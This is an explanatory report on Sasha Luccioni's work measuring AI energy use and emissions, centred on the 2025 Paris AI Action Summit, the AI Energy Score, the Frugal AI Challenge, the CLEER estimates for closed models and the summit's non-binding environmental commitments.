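# Sasha Luccioni and sustainable AI at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

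## How did the environment reach the agenda of the Paris summit, and why was Luccioni there?

The AI Action Summit brought governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France hosted it and India co-chaired it. Sasha Luccioni, a computer scientist who measures the energy use and carbon emissions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, spoke at two of the events around it. A few weeks before the summit, the Washington AI Network (2024) introduced her as AI and climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular platform for sharing open AI models. She later co-founded a consulting firm, Sustainable AI Group, and is its chief scientific officer, according to Trellis in *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*.

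The Paris summit was the third in a series. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about the risks of the most advanced AI models, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety there. The second, in Seoul in May 2024, kept safety at the centre and added innovation and inclusivity. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) recounts how President Emmanuel Macron broadened the agenda for Paris to other fields, including climate change and energy use. The French Foreign Ministry has since described this as an effort to widen the subject beyond risks. The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the next two were called the AI Seoul Summit and the AI Action Summit, and some people criticised the shift away from safety. A fourth, the AI Impact Summit, followed in New Delhi in February 2026.

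### Where the environment stood in the programme

The preparatory work for the Paris summit was divided into five themes, each with its own envoy: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The environment was not one of the themes and had no envoy.

The environment reached the agenda as one of the summit's three objectives. The French Foreign Ministry listed them in *AI Action Summit* (2025) as wide access to reliable AI, more environmentally friendly AI, and effective global governance. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers wrote that AI was on "an untenable trajectory when it comes to energy use" and cited a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. They wanted participants to commit to low-carbon energy, research on AI's environmental impact, evaluation of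 models on that basis, and new standards.

Sustainable AI was an objective of the summit but not one of its five themes, and it appeared under two of them. In the press kit, the passage on a more sustainable model for AI comes at the end of the pages on innovation and culture, after copyright and the news media. It credits the work of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the official aims of all five themes and lists "environmental outcomes" under public interest AI.

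France had its own reasons to want the subject on the agenda. It was already promoting "frugal AI", which means using the smallest model and the least energy that will do the task. It had published a voluntary standard for this in June 2024, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). France also had electricity to sell. The press kit describes French power as 93% "decarbonized" in 2023 and presents the country as a good place to build data centres. Its official policies of asking the world to use less energy and encouraging data centres in France were slightly at odds.

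Limiting AI's environmental impact was also among the popular ideas in a public consultation before the summit. Context reported on a joint statement in which campaign groups, among them Climate Action Network Europe and Amnesty International, called on AI companies to stop using fossil fuels and to be open about the environmental effects of their planned infrastructure.

Most of the environmental discussion took place at side events. The main one was the Forum for Sustainable AI, which the ecology ministry held on 11 February at its official residence, the Hôtel de Roquelaure. In *Official AI Action Summit Forum for Sustainable AI*, the Coalition for Sustainable AI expected about 200 people and offered a webcast for everyone else. In *What to remember from the Forum for Sustainable AI?*, Greentech Innovation put attendance over the day at more than 300. The ministry launched the Coalition,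 a voluntary group of companies, states and organisations, at the forum.

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's programme, *Forum pour l'IA durable*, had sessions on AI's infrastructure, uses and models. Sustainability executives from Google and Nvidia shared the first panel with the chief energy economist of the International Energy Agency. Industry critic Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute gave the opening keynote. She said the institute, a think tank, exists to challenge AI's current trajectory (*AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Delivers Keynote Address*, 2025).

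Several smaller events came before and after:

- On 7 February the Institut Polytechnique de Paris ran a research symposium called "AI for a sustainable future" on its campus in Palaiseau, outside the city.
- The same day about 600 people attended a mock trial at the Sorbonne on whether there is an AI to save the planet. Nine public institutions organised it, according to the booklet that Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, published (2025).
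- Also on 7 February, UN bodies, researchers and officials met at the ecology ministry's offices in La Défense to discuss how generative AI could make long environmental reports easier to use.
- On 12 February, the day after the summit closed, the OECD held *The hidden costs of AI* (2025), a session on energy and water.

Agnès Pannier-Runacher, the ecology minister, said this was the first international AI summit with the green transition at its core. But the consultancy Carbone 4 wrote in *Is Generative AI Generating Climate Change?* that climate "took a back seat" and that the footprint of generative AI got no in-depth discussion. The timetable supports Carbone 4's view, at least as far as the leaders are concerned. The Forum spent a full day on the subject, with a German state secretary and a Rwandan minister on the programme, but it ran during the leaders' session, when the heads of state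 and government were in another building, the Grand Palais.

### AI's footprint, and how Luccioni came to measure it

Luccioni was researching ways for AI to help with climate change when, around 2019, she started to wonder whether AI was part of the problem, according to TIME's profile, *Sasha Luccioni*. She also continued her earlier work, and belongs to Climate Change AI, a volunteer organisation that funds projects and runs workshops on using AI for climate action.

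Her first contribution on AI's environmental impact was helping to create CodeCarbon, free software that estimates the emissions of the computing it monitors. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, announced it with the consultancy BCG's data science arm, Haverford College and the software company Comet.ml in *Top AI Experts Create CodeCarbon* (2020). When the TIME profile appeared, developers had downloaded it more than a million times.

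The calculation behind such estimates is simple. Meta's researchers set out a version of it in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on their language model of that name:

energy = hours of chip use × power drawn per chip × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the local grid

The overhead term covers electricity the building uses for things like cooling. The last term, carbon intensity, is the amount of carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour generated, and it can affect the result more than any feature of the model. Emissions are usually given in CO2-equivalent, which converts the other greenhouse gases to the same scale.

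Luccioni's best-known application of this was to BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A large research collaboration trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated the emissions from that electricity at about 24.7 tonnes in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*.

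BLOOM's emissions were low for a model of its size because it was trained on France's low-carbon grid. The *LLaMA* paper compares BLOOM with OPT, a Meta model of similar size. BLOOM's grid emitted 0.057 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and OPT's emitted 0.231, and the models' total emissions were 27 and 82 tonnes respectively. (The figure for BLOOM is a little higher here because the formula adds overhead.) Dividing each total by its grid's intensity shows that OPT used about a quarter less electricity than BLOOM but emitted three times as much carbon.

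Electricity for the final training run is only one part of the footprint. When Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat added other processes, including equipment manufacturing, BLOOM's total doubled to 50.5 tonnes. Test runs also add to the footprint, and the final run accounted for only about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing. The footprint also includes the mining of minerals for hardware and the water used to cool data centres and make chips, both of which were much less studied.

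The other large item is inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. One request uses very little energy, but a popular product may handle billions a day. The companies' own figures for inference's share varied widely. Meta attributed about a third of its machine-learning carbon footprint to inference in 2021, Google put it at 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2022, and Amazon's cloud business estimated 80 to 90% of computing demand. These are shares of different things, so they are not directly comparable, and none of them shows how much energy a particular model uses for a particular task.

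In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured that using 88 open models and 10 common tasks, such as sorting texts into categories, summarising and generating images. They ran each model 1,000 times on each dataset, repeated every set of runs ten times, and recorded the electricity used with CodeCarbon. They used the same type of chip in one region throughout, so the differences came from the models and tasks.

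A thousand text classifications took 0.002 kilowatt-hours on average, a thousand text generations 0.047, and a thousand images 2.9, more than 1,400 times the first figure. General-purpose models also used far more energy than small specialised ones doing the same job, even when the researchers controlled for size. This result is the main scientific support for frugal AI. The comparison between tasks is still useful, but the absolute numbers are dated and were never meant to describe a commercial chatbot. The general-purpose models in the test were small even then, and the researchers ran requests one at a time, whereas a busy service can process many together.

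### What outsiders could not measure

All of this work needed access to the model. CodeCarbon runs on the machine that does the computing. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights (the learned parameters). An outsider can send it a request over the internet but cannot tell which chips produced the answer, how many were used, or which power grid supplied them. *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA* (2025), a position paper that the French research institute Inria and the ecology ministry coordinated for the summit, lists system size, training data, update frequency and the volume of inference among the facts that are not always public.

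Researchers can estimate emissions they cannot measure, but the accuracy varies. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 emitted about 15,000 tonnes, roughly 600 times the figure for BLOOM's electricity and close to an earlier outside estimate. The same method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, where the published range is 50 to 80, because the researchers made inaccurate assumptions about its location and electricity mix. They could identify that error by comparing their result with BLOOM's published figures, but the GPT-4 result can be compared only with other estimates.

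Four months after the summit, *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models released since 2010 and found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then fell. In May 2025, 84% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different language models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT on its own website, so the real share was probably higher.

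Where companies don't disclose AI's environmental impact, weak figures circulate instead. One widely repeated claim is that a ChatGPT request uses ten times the energy of a Google search. Luccioni and her co-authors traced it to a remark in a 2023 interview by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, combined with a figure for search that Google had published in 2009. Greentech Innovation's recap of the Forum for Sustainable AI repeats the claim as fact. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) finds that transparency about environmental impact is still not a priority for many companies in the sector.

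### Luccioni's week in Paris

By early 2025, Luccioni had spent about five years on the question that the French Ministry of Ecological Transition wanted to raise at the summit. *TIME* had named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2024, and she was developing the AI Energy Score, an energy rating for models. It also helped that she worked for Hugging Face, which the summit's press kit lists among France's leading AI companies. The company had organised the Frugal AI Challenge, a competition in energy-efficient AI, with the ministry and the volunteer group Data for Good, according to the ministry's *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025).

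Luccioni was an obvious person to invite, and she was also among colleagues. Anne-Laure Ligozat, her co-author on the BLOOM study, sat on the Forum's first panel, and David Rolnick, a co-founder of Climate Change AI, was on the programme before lunch. The position paper from Inria and the ministry cites one of her articles on the drawbacks of ever-larger models.

Luccioni made three appearances that week. On Friday 7 February she took part in the symposium in Palaiseau. Greentech Innovation's *Global Summit for Action on AI* lists her there with Thomas Le Goff of Télécom Paris, Ann Nowé of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Ricardo Vinuesa of KTH in Stockholm. The television channel France 24 published a studio interview with her, *Paris AI Summit* (2025), dated 8 February. On Tuesday 11 February she spoke at the Forum for Sustainable AI. The programme lists her fifteen-minute keynote, "The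 AI Compass", at 15:55 and her return to the stage at 16:10 for the presentation of the Frugal AI Challenge winners.

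## What did Luccioni present in Paris?

Luccioni's keynote at the Forum for Sustainable AI was titled "The AI Compass: Guiding technology towards a more sustainable future". The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Tentative Agenda for the Plenary Room* summarises the talk, but the organisers wrote the summary before the event, so it may not match what she said. The fifteen-minute talk was to begin by observing that performance is usually the only indicator people use when they train and run AI models, and to ask what would happen if energy efficiency became a key indicator too. It would then cover existing tools for measuring efficiency, ways to improve it, and how much energy they save.

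Luccioni had made a similar point a few days earlier in her France 24 television interview. She said that governments and citizens adopt an AI tool because "some tech company said that it has the best accuracy". She wanted them to ask more questions first, including how much energy the tool uses.

In Paris, Luccioni presented the AI Energy Score, a tool that could supply the missing indicator, and the results of a competition that judged entries on both accuracy and energy use.

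### How the AI Energy Score works

The AI Energy Score is a public rating, from one to five stars, of how much energy an AI model uses on a given task. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) launched it on 11 February, the day of the keynote, with 166 models and 10 tasks. Salesforce announced it the same week as a joint project with Hugging Face, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. The summit's organisers had accepted the project under an earlier name, which came from Energy Star, the US government's efficiency label for appliances. The entry under that name, the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), also lists Meta as a collaborator.

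The AI Energy Score documentation sets out the method, which goes like this:

1. **Choose a task.** The ten tasks are generating text, summarising, finding the answer to a question in a passage, sorting texts into two categories, judging how similar two sentences are, classifying images, finding objects in images, transcribing speech, generating images and captioning images. They were among the most popular on Hugging Face's platform.
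2. **Assemble the test data.** Each task has 1,000 items, taken in equal parts from three existing datasets. The text-sorting test, for example, mixes film reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.
3. **Run the model.** It processes the items one at a time on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centres. The testers do this ten times.
4. **Record the energy.** CodeCarbon, the software Luccioni helped to create, tracks the electricity. The score is the GPU's average consumption over the ten runs, in watt-hours per 1,000 requests.
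5. **Give out the stars.** A model's stars depend on how it compares with other models on the same task. Text generators compete in three size classes, because the largest ones need several GPUs.

The score leaves out a lot, mostly on purpose. CodeCarbon also records the electricity that the main processor and memory use, but this does not count towards the stars because the team wanted to compare models, not the machines around them. The score also excludes storage, networking, cooling, training and hardware manufacture. Calculating a total for a data centre requires adding the other components and then multiplying by the building's overhead. The score does not measure quality either, and the documentation advises users to look at accuracy and speed separately.

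The documentation gives two conflicting rules for assigning stars. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy figures into five equal bands. The other gives five stars to the most efficient fifth of the models, four to the next fifth, and so on. The AI Energy Score leaderboard follows the first rule, at least for image generation. Its twelve image generators range from 187 to 1,640 watt-hours, so each band is about 291 watt-hours wide, and seven models fall in the five-star band. Under the second rule, two or three would have received five stars.

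This matters because one very inefficient model stretches the scale for all the others. In the question-answering task, the least efficient model, t5-11b, used 178 watt-hours. As a result, t5-base gets five stars at 34 watt-hours, the same rating as a tiny model that used about 600 times less energy. The watt-hour figures are a better guide than the stars.

### What the difference between two models adds up to

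For example, Stability AI's image generator sd-turbo used 189.86 watt-hours for 1,000 requests and has five stars on the leaderboard. Stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0, from the same company, used 1,639.85 watt-hours for the same number of requests and has one star.

difference per 1,000 requests = 1,639.85 − 189.86 ≈ 1,450 watt-hours, or 1.45 kilowatt-hours

difference per million requests = 1.45 × 1,000 = 1,450 kilowatt-hours

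That is about 83 kilograms of CO2-equivalent on the French grid that powered BLOOM's training, at 0.057 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. It is about 583 kilograms with electricity from an efficient gas plant, for which the documentation gives 0.402 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Both figures cover only the GPU, so the real difference would be larger with cooling and the rest of the server included. But a busy service processes many requests together, which lowers the energy for each image. The leaderboard doesn't measure whether sd-turbo's images are good enough for the job.

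### How a closed model could get a rating

Anyone could submit an open model by entering its name in an online portal, and Hugging Face would run the test on its own machines. Developers of closed models would not hand over their weights, so the project offered them a software container, a sealed package holding the test and the measuring tools. A developer could run it on its own H100 chips, upload the log files and sign a statement about the results.

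The weakness of this arrangement was that nobody could make developers use it, so the project tried to create demand. Its documentation includes a sample question for companies to put in their tenders, asking suppliers for an AI Energy Score or an equivalent, and a sample contract clause under which failing to disclose could count as a breach. It also suggests that lawmakers could set a minimum efficiency for models that run continuously or have many users.

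### The Frugal AI Challenge

After her keynote, Luccioni stayed on stage to introduce the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge. The organisers had run it over four weeks in January 2025, in partnership with the summit. Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge* counts 64 final submissions across three tasks, each with a sponsor that had a practical use for the result:

- **Text:** detecting climate misinformation. The sponsor, the campaign group QuotaClimat, wanted to check thousands of hours of television and radio transcripts. Doing that with a commercial closed model could take hundreds of hours and cost thousands of dollars.
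- **Images:** spotting early signs of forest fires in pictures from cameras on site, for Pyronear. The model has to run on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, in forests with no internet connection.
- **Sound:** recognising illegal logging in forest recordings, for Rainforest Connection. This also has to work offline.

So in these tasks a small model was a practical requirement as well as an environmental preference. Luccioni had told France 24 that the AI models that help the climate are usually small and built for one task, and that people hear less about them than about chatbots. She gave the example of a project in Canada that uses cameras with AI to monitor moths and has found species new to the researchers.

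The judges measured each model's accuracy on a test set that the participants could not see, and used CodeCarbon to measure the energy it took in training and in use. The announcement gives no formula for combining the two measures, so it is hard to tell how far lower energy use could make up for lower accuracy.

The winners were "Consulting for Good" for images, "The Quefrency Guardian" for sound, and "A lightweight SentenceBERT + MLP approach to lower emissions" for text. The text winner classifies sentences without generating any text. SentenceBERT, a small language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, then uses those numbers to pick a category.

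The AI Energy Score leaderboard gives an idea of how much energy such a design can save, although the winning entry was not among the models tested. On the text-sorting task, a small model of the same family, distilbert-imdb, used 0.22 watt-hours per 1,000 texts. The largest model on the list, t5-11b, a general-purpose model that writes its answer out as text, used 27.79 watt-hours, well over 100 times as much. These figures measure only energy use, not how well either model would catch climate misinformation, which is harder than deciding whether a film review is positive.

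### What the rating could not do

At launch, Hugging Face said it wanted to test as many models as possible, "especially proprietary ones that are being used by millions of users a day". Salesforce announced that it would be the first developer to disclose data for its proprietary models, and Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts* names three of them: SFR-Embedding, xLAM and SF-TextBase. SFR-Embedding-Mistral used more energy than any of the other 18 models on the sentence-similarity task and got one star. The leaderboard also includes OpenAI and Google models whose weights the companies had released, such as Whisper for speech and Gemma for text, but not the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

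Running one request at a time makes the test fair between models, but it may hide the effect of model size on energy use. SmolLM-1.7B has more than twelve times as many parameters as SmolLM-135M, yet they used 7.64 and 7.28 watt-hours. A reader asked about this under the launch post. A single request probably uses so little of the capacity of a chip as powerful as the H100 that the chip's fixed energy use far outweighs any difference between the models.

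A rating per request doesn't measure changes in the number of requests. When something becomes cheaper or more efficient, people may use more of it, which can cancel some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the image example, sd-turbo used about 8.6 times less energy than the larger model, so if people made more than 8.6 times as many images, total consumption would go up. No one can tell from the leaderboard alone how likely that is.

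Luccioni took up this problem a few months after the summit. ENS's *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) announces a talk she gave as holder of a chair in AI and social justice at the École normale supérieure, a university in Paris. She planned to present her work on AI's direct and indirect environmental impacts and propose ways to measure rebound effects, which she attributed to interacting material, behavioural and economic effects. She reasonably treated the size of the rebound as still unmeasured, so the AI Energy Score can show that one model is more efficient than another without showing that choosing it will reduce AI's total energy use.

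Her later public advice went beyond efficiency. In a report on another of her talks, AI for Good (2025) lists transparency, renewable energy, and more conscious choices by users and institutions, such as using a simple calculator instead of AI. Not using AI for tasks that don't need it can save energy without a more efficient model.

### The second round of ratings

According to the documentation, a new AI Energy Score leaderboard is due about every six months. The second round of tests took ten months, and the December 2025 leaderboard had new results only for text models. The other nine tasks still had their February figures.

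Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, then head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, led the new round, which tested 40 open models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. They found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, used 30 times more power on average over 1,000 prompts than models that cannot reason in this way or had the feature switched off (Fortune, 2025). The difference can be much larger for individual models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus appears in two of the leaderboard's tables, at 18 and 9,462 watt-hours per 1,000 requests, presumably with reasoning off and on.

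The update also made the stars harder to use. According to the documentation, the team will recalculate every model's stars whenever new models join, but the older ratings did not change. Microsoft's phi-4, from the February round, has one star at 28.74 watt-hours, while Google's gemma-3-4b-pt, from the December round and in the same size class, has four stars at 34.39. A buyer who compares stars across the two rounds could easily pick the model that uses more energy.

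### Estimating closed models with CLEER

By the autumn of 2026 the most popular models still had no ratings. No AI company had published figures comparing the energy use of its models, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Salesforce's ratings are arguably an exception, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had nothing similar. On 29 September 2026 Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, who had by then founded Sustainable AI Group together, published CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of models they could not measure.

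An earlier project, EcoLogits, estimated the energy use of closed models partly from rumours about how many parameters they had. CLEER relies on how the models perform, which outsiders can observe.

The first step is to test open models under realistic conditions. Sustainable AI Group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 of them, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The researchers varied the hardware, the number of requests in each batch and how the chips shared the work, all of which the AI Energy Score had held constant. The results let them plot how power use changes with performance.

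Next, they matched each closed model with the open models that behave most like it, and used the measured power curves to project its energy use per token (a word or part of a word). Saporiti (2026) writes in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that they matched the models mainly by speed. He says the speeds come from the AI companies themselves, whereas Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* refers to "observed performance".

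Speed is a useful clue because energy is power multiplied by time. If two models produce text equally fast on the same equipment, they probably use similar amounts of energy. But outsiders don't know what equipment a closed model runs on or how many users share it, and different set-ups can reach the same speed while using different amounts of power. That is a good reason to give a range instead of a single number. The group also calibrates its estimates against the few figures providers have disclosed.

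The researchers estimated energy use differently for Google's Gemini models because these run on Google's own chips, and outsiders have no tool for measuring how much energy those chips use. They started from a figure Google has published and adjusted it for the models' observed performance, the chips' known power needs and assumptions about how Google deploys them. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, to produce a range of estimates. Comparisons between Gemini and other companies' models are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models from the same company.

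The results that Sustainable AI Group highlights are ratios:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- On average, a company's more capable models (Opus from Anthropic or Sol from OpenAI, for example) took close to four times the energy of its light ones, like Haiku and Terra.
- A typical agentic session, in which the model carries out a longer job such as coding, used 27 times as much as a typical chat with the same model.
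- In about one in five head-to-head comparisons, the model with the lower price had the higher estimated energy use.
- Newer models were not noticeably more efficient than older ones.

Saporiti adds that Anthropic's models came out highest for both energy and emissions. However, CLEER gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so the comparison doesn't account for some models tending to write shorter answers than others.

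The emissions figures also assume by default that the data centre burns gas on site, at 640 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, about eleven times the intensity of the French grid when BLOOM was in training. Users can change this setting. Unlike the AI Energy Score, CLEER includes the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling, and its emissions figures also cover making the hardware and building the data centre. Their figures are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

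Sustainable AI Group has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on their AI emissions and offers them more detailed figures for their accounts. It tried out CLEER with Etsy, Hg and Sovos. But it has published its data and a technical report so others can check the work, and it plans to replace its estimates with real measurements whenever a provider releases trustworthy ones. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News he hopes providers will "prove it with some actual data" if they think the numbers are badly wrong.

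## What was promised in Paris, and what did Luccioni make of it?

The AI Action Summit (2025) ended with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". One of its six priorities is to make AI sustainable, and a single paragraph deals with energy. In that paragraph, the signatories say they discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", and that this led to sharing knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable AI systems, promoting an international discussion of AI and the environment, welcoming an observatory at the International Energy Agency (IEA), and showcasing energy-friendly innovation.

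None of this requires a signatory to do anything new. The paragraph has no target, date or reporting duty, and no request for companies to publish their energy use. The organisers had hoped for commitments to low-carbon energy and to evaluating models on their environmental impact, but the statement contains neither.

The published list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 in all. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The environmental passage was probably not the UK's reason, because the French Ministry of Ecological Transition lists the British government as a supporter of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched the same day.

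### The Coalition's terms

The founding document of the Coalition for Sustainable AI is more detailed than the summit statement but has no more legal force. It places the Coalition "outside the framework of international law", and joining carries no binding commitment. Companies, associations and research institutes can become members, while governments and international organisations can become supporters. Both can sign up with an online form and must endorse a "shared vision", but they don't have to fund, join or endorse any of the projects the Coalition lists.

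The vision covers standard methods for measuring AI's impact, analysis of its whole life cycle from mining to electronic waste, research on more efficient algorithms, and infrastructure in line with global environmental commitments. It also calls for mechanisms that let companies report the environmental impact of their AI products. This part is closest to Luccioni's work, but it doesn't specify who should set up the mechanisms or by when.

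The organisers kept the arrangement loose partly because many companies, institutes and UN bodies already had projects under way, which a new organisation might have duplicated. They also reserved practical commitments for subjects with a stronger consensus. On the environment, they argued, decision-makers, engineers and investors first needed to share facts, data and standards.

That is a fair argument against setting limits in early 2025, because a government can hardly cap the energy a model uses per request if nobody agrees on how to measure it. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, since a company can publish a data centre's electricity bill without waiting for a new standard.

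Official counts of the founding partners differ:

- The ministry's press kit of 11 February 2025 gives 91 partners, including 39 companies and ten countries.
- Its online announcement of the same day, updated on 21 February, also gives 91 partners and ten countries, but 37 tech companies.
- The version that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) posted on 17 February gives "over 100 partners" and eleven countries.

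The founding members included Hugging Face, Luccioni's employer; Salesforce and Cohere, its partners on the AI Energy Score; and Nvidia, IBM, Baidu and the French AI developer Mistral AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are not on the founding list, so the makers of the best-known closed models had not even endorsed the vision.

### The observatory and the standards roadmap

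The Coalition's first projects included the Frugal AI Challenge, the position paper that Inria coordinated, and a research inventory that Climate Change AI prepared for policymakers. Two other projects were more likely to affect what outsiders could learn about AI's energy use.

The first was the IEA's observatory on energy and AI. The agency planned to analyse the electricity use of data centres and AI models, collect case studies of AI in the energy sector, and follow new technologies such as storage. It would rely on regional estimates and published methods. Companies did not have to give it data, and a regional total cannot show how much energy a particular model uses. The observatory would still give governments a common set of figures. Euronews (2025) quoted an expert who criticised the summit's declaration but looked forward to the observatory's results.

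The second was a roadmap for measurement standards. Experts from the International Organization for Standardization, the International Telecommunication Union and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had started work on it in October 2024 to keep standards bodies from writing methods that contradict each other. This problem affects even Luccioni's own two tools, the AI Energy Score and CLEER, whose figures are not comparable. The roadmap is a plan for cooperation, not a standard, and companies can ignore even a finished standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

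### "Plug, baby, plug"

The largest sums announced in Paris were for building more data centres. According to CSIS, France secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years. *France's nuclear power supply to fuel AI* (Nover, 2025) reported that one gigawatt of dedicated nuclear power would supply the new investments. France had also struck a data-centre deal with the United Arab Emirates.

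On 10 February President Macron presented French electricity as the country's advantage. He referred to a friend across the ocean who says "drill, baby, drill", and said, "Here, there is no need to drill. It's plug, baby, plug" (Dastin and Howcroft, 2025, *Macron promotes France's electric-powered AI*).

Investment pledges are not usually enforceable either. The government's agreement with Fluidstack, a British AI cloud company that planned to build one of the world's largest low-carbon supercomputers in France, was a memorandum of understanding. But the investment pledges were much more specific than the environmental ones. They included sums of money and the names of companies, and the French utility EDF had chosen four sites on its own land for data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

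A gigawatt is a lot of electricity. At full load all year, it comes to:

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours

A site of that size would use as much electricity every 26 minutes as BLOOM's entire training did. It would emit about 500,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year at the French grid's carbon intensity at the time of that training, or about 3.5 million tonnes if its electricity came from an efficient gas plant. So Macron was right that building in France avoids most of the emissions, but a large enough data centre there still has a large carbon footprint.

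Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reports that after the summit, Macron also persuaded the Japanese investor SoftBank to put as much as €75 billion into French projects.

### What Luccioni said before the leaders met

Luccioni discussed the Emirati deal in her France 24 interview, two days before the summit opened. The presenter suggested that it might make economic sense but would cause a lot of pollution. Luccioni partly disagreed, saying that if the data centres were in France, the energy would at least be low-carbon, though "not renewable quite".

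Luccioni objected to the emphasis on "sovereign compute", data centres that a country hosts or controls so that it doesn't depend on others. She said this "often goes against sustainability principles", and that continuing to build big data centres might make things worse. She didn't explain the conflict in detail. One likely reason is that countries will build more capacity in total if each wants its own than if they share, and some have much dirtier electricity grids than France.

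Luccioni preferred to spread computing over smaller sites and make it more efficient. She suggested, for example, putting small data centres in disused city warehouses and using their waste heat to warm people's homes. She admitted that this lacked the "pizzazz" of a multi-billion deal. Small sites would be poorly suited to training the largest models, which need huge numbers of closely connected chips, but she was arguing for smaller models.

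Luccioni called the summit itself "so impactful" because it brought together technology executives, government leaders, researchers and citizens' groups, who don't normally meet. She saw getting them to talk as a first step.

The presenter also brought up an opinion piece in *Le Monde* in which a group of NGOs accused AI of accelerating ecological disaster, and asked how to begin addressing such concerns. "I think the start of everything is transparency," Luccioni replied. She said users and NGOs lacked information about AI's impacts and where its data came from. She expected legislation to be a key part of fixing that, which went further than the Coalition's reliance on companies to volunteer.

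Luccioni connected energy use with questions of power and fairness. Very large models are hard for outsiders to study, she said, so they can discriminate in ways nobody understands. They are also expensive, so big technology companies tend to own them, while universities and people in the Global South can own smaller ones. She had recently co-written a paper on these links with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, and a researcher from Inria. She also wanted governments to demand more accountability for the AI tools they adopt, including about what data the tools were trained on and what happens to the data users enter.

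Luccioni gave the interview before the leaders met, so she was not judging what they agreed. Web searches in English and French found no later comment by her on the final texts.

### Harsher judgments

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, refused to join the Coalition. Its directors, Müller and Spielkamp, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the Coalition would "merely feign resolve" over the climate crisis because it had no enforceable obligations, and that their organisation does not generally take part in "window-dressing". They also objected to the idea that clean nuclear power meant there was little need to worry about the growth of AI. But they thought the summit had made the sustainability of AI a subject of international politics, and that it would remain one.

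At the Forum for Sustainable AI, where Luccioni spoke in the afternoon, Myers West (2025) told the morning audience that "no version of the current AI boom" would lead to a sustainable future. She cited an estimate by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels that electricity demand from European data centres could rise by up to 160% by 2030. She called nuclear energy largely a "dangerous distraction", because small new reactors take a long time to build and restarting old plants carries safety risks.

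This last argument applies less to France, which already has working reactors. *Within Bounds*, a Green Screen Coalition statement that more than 100 organisations signed for the summit, makes a better argument against the French plans. It argues that if data centres take up clean electricity that other sectors need, emissions move elsewhere. The argument is about renewables, but it also applies to nuclear power, because a megawatt-hour that goes to a French data centre cannot replace gas in a neighbouring country.

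*Within Bounds* called for AI infrastructure to run without fossil fuels and for governments to put caps or moratoria on data centres' energy demand. It also called for operators to publish each site's electricity, water and fossil fuel use, and for technology companies to end contracts that provide AI to the oil and gas industry.

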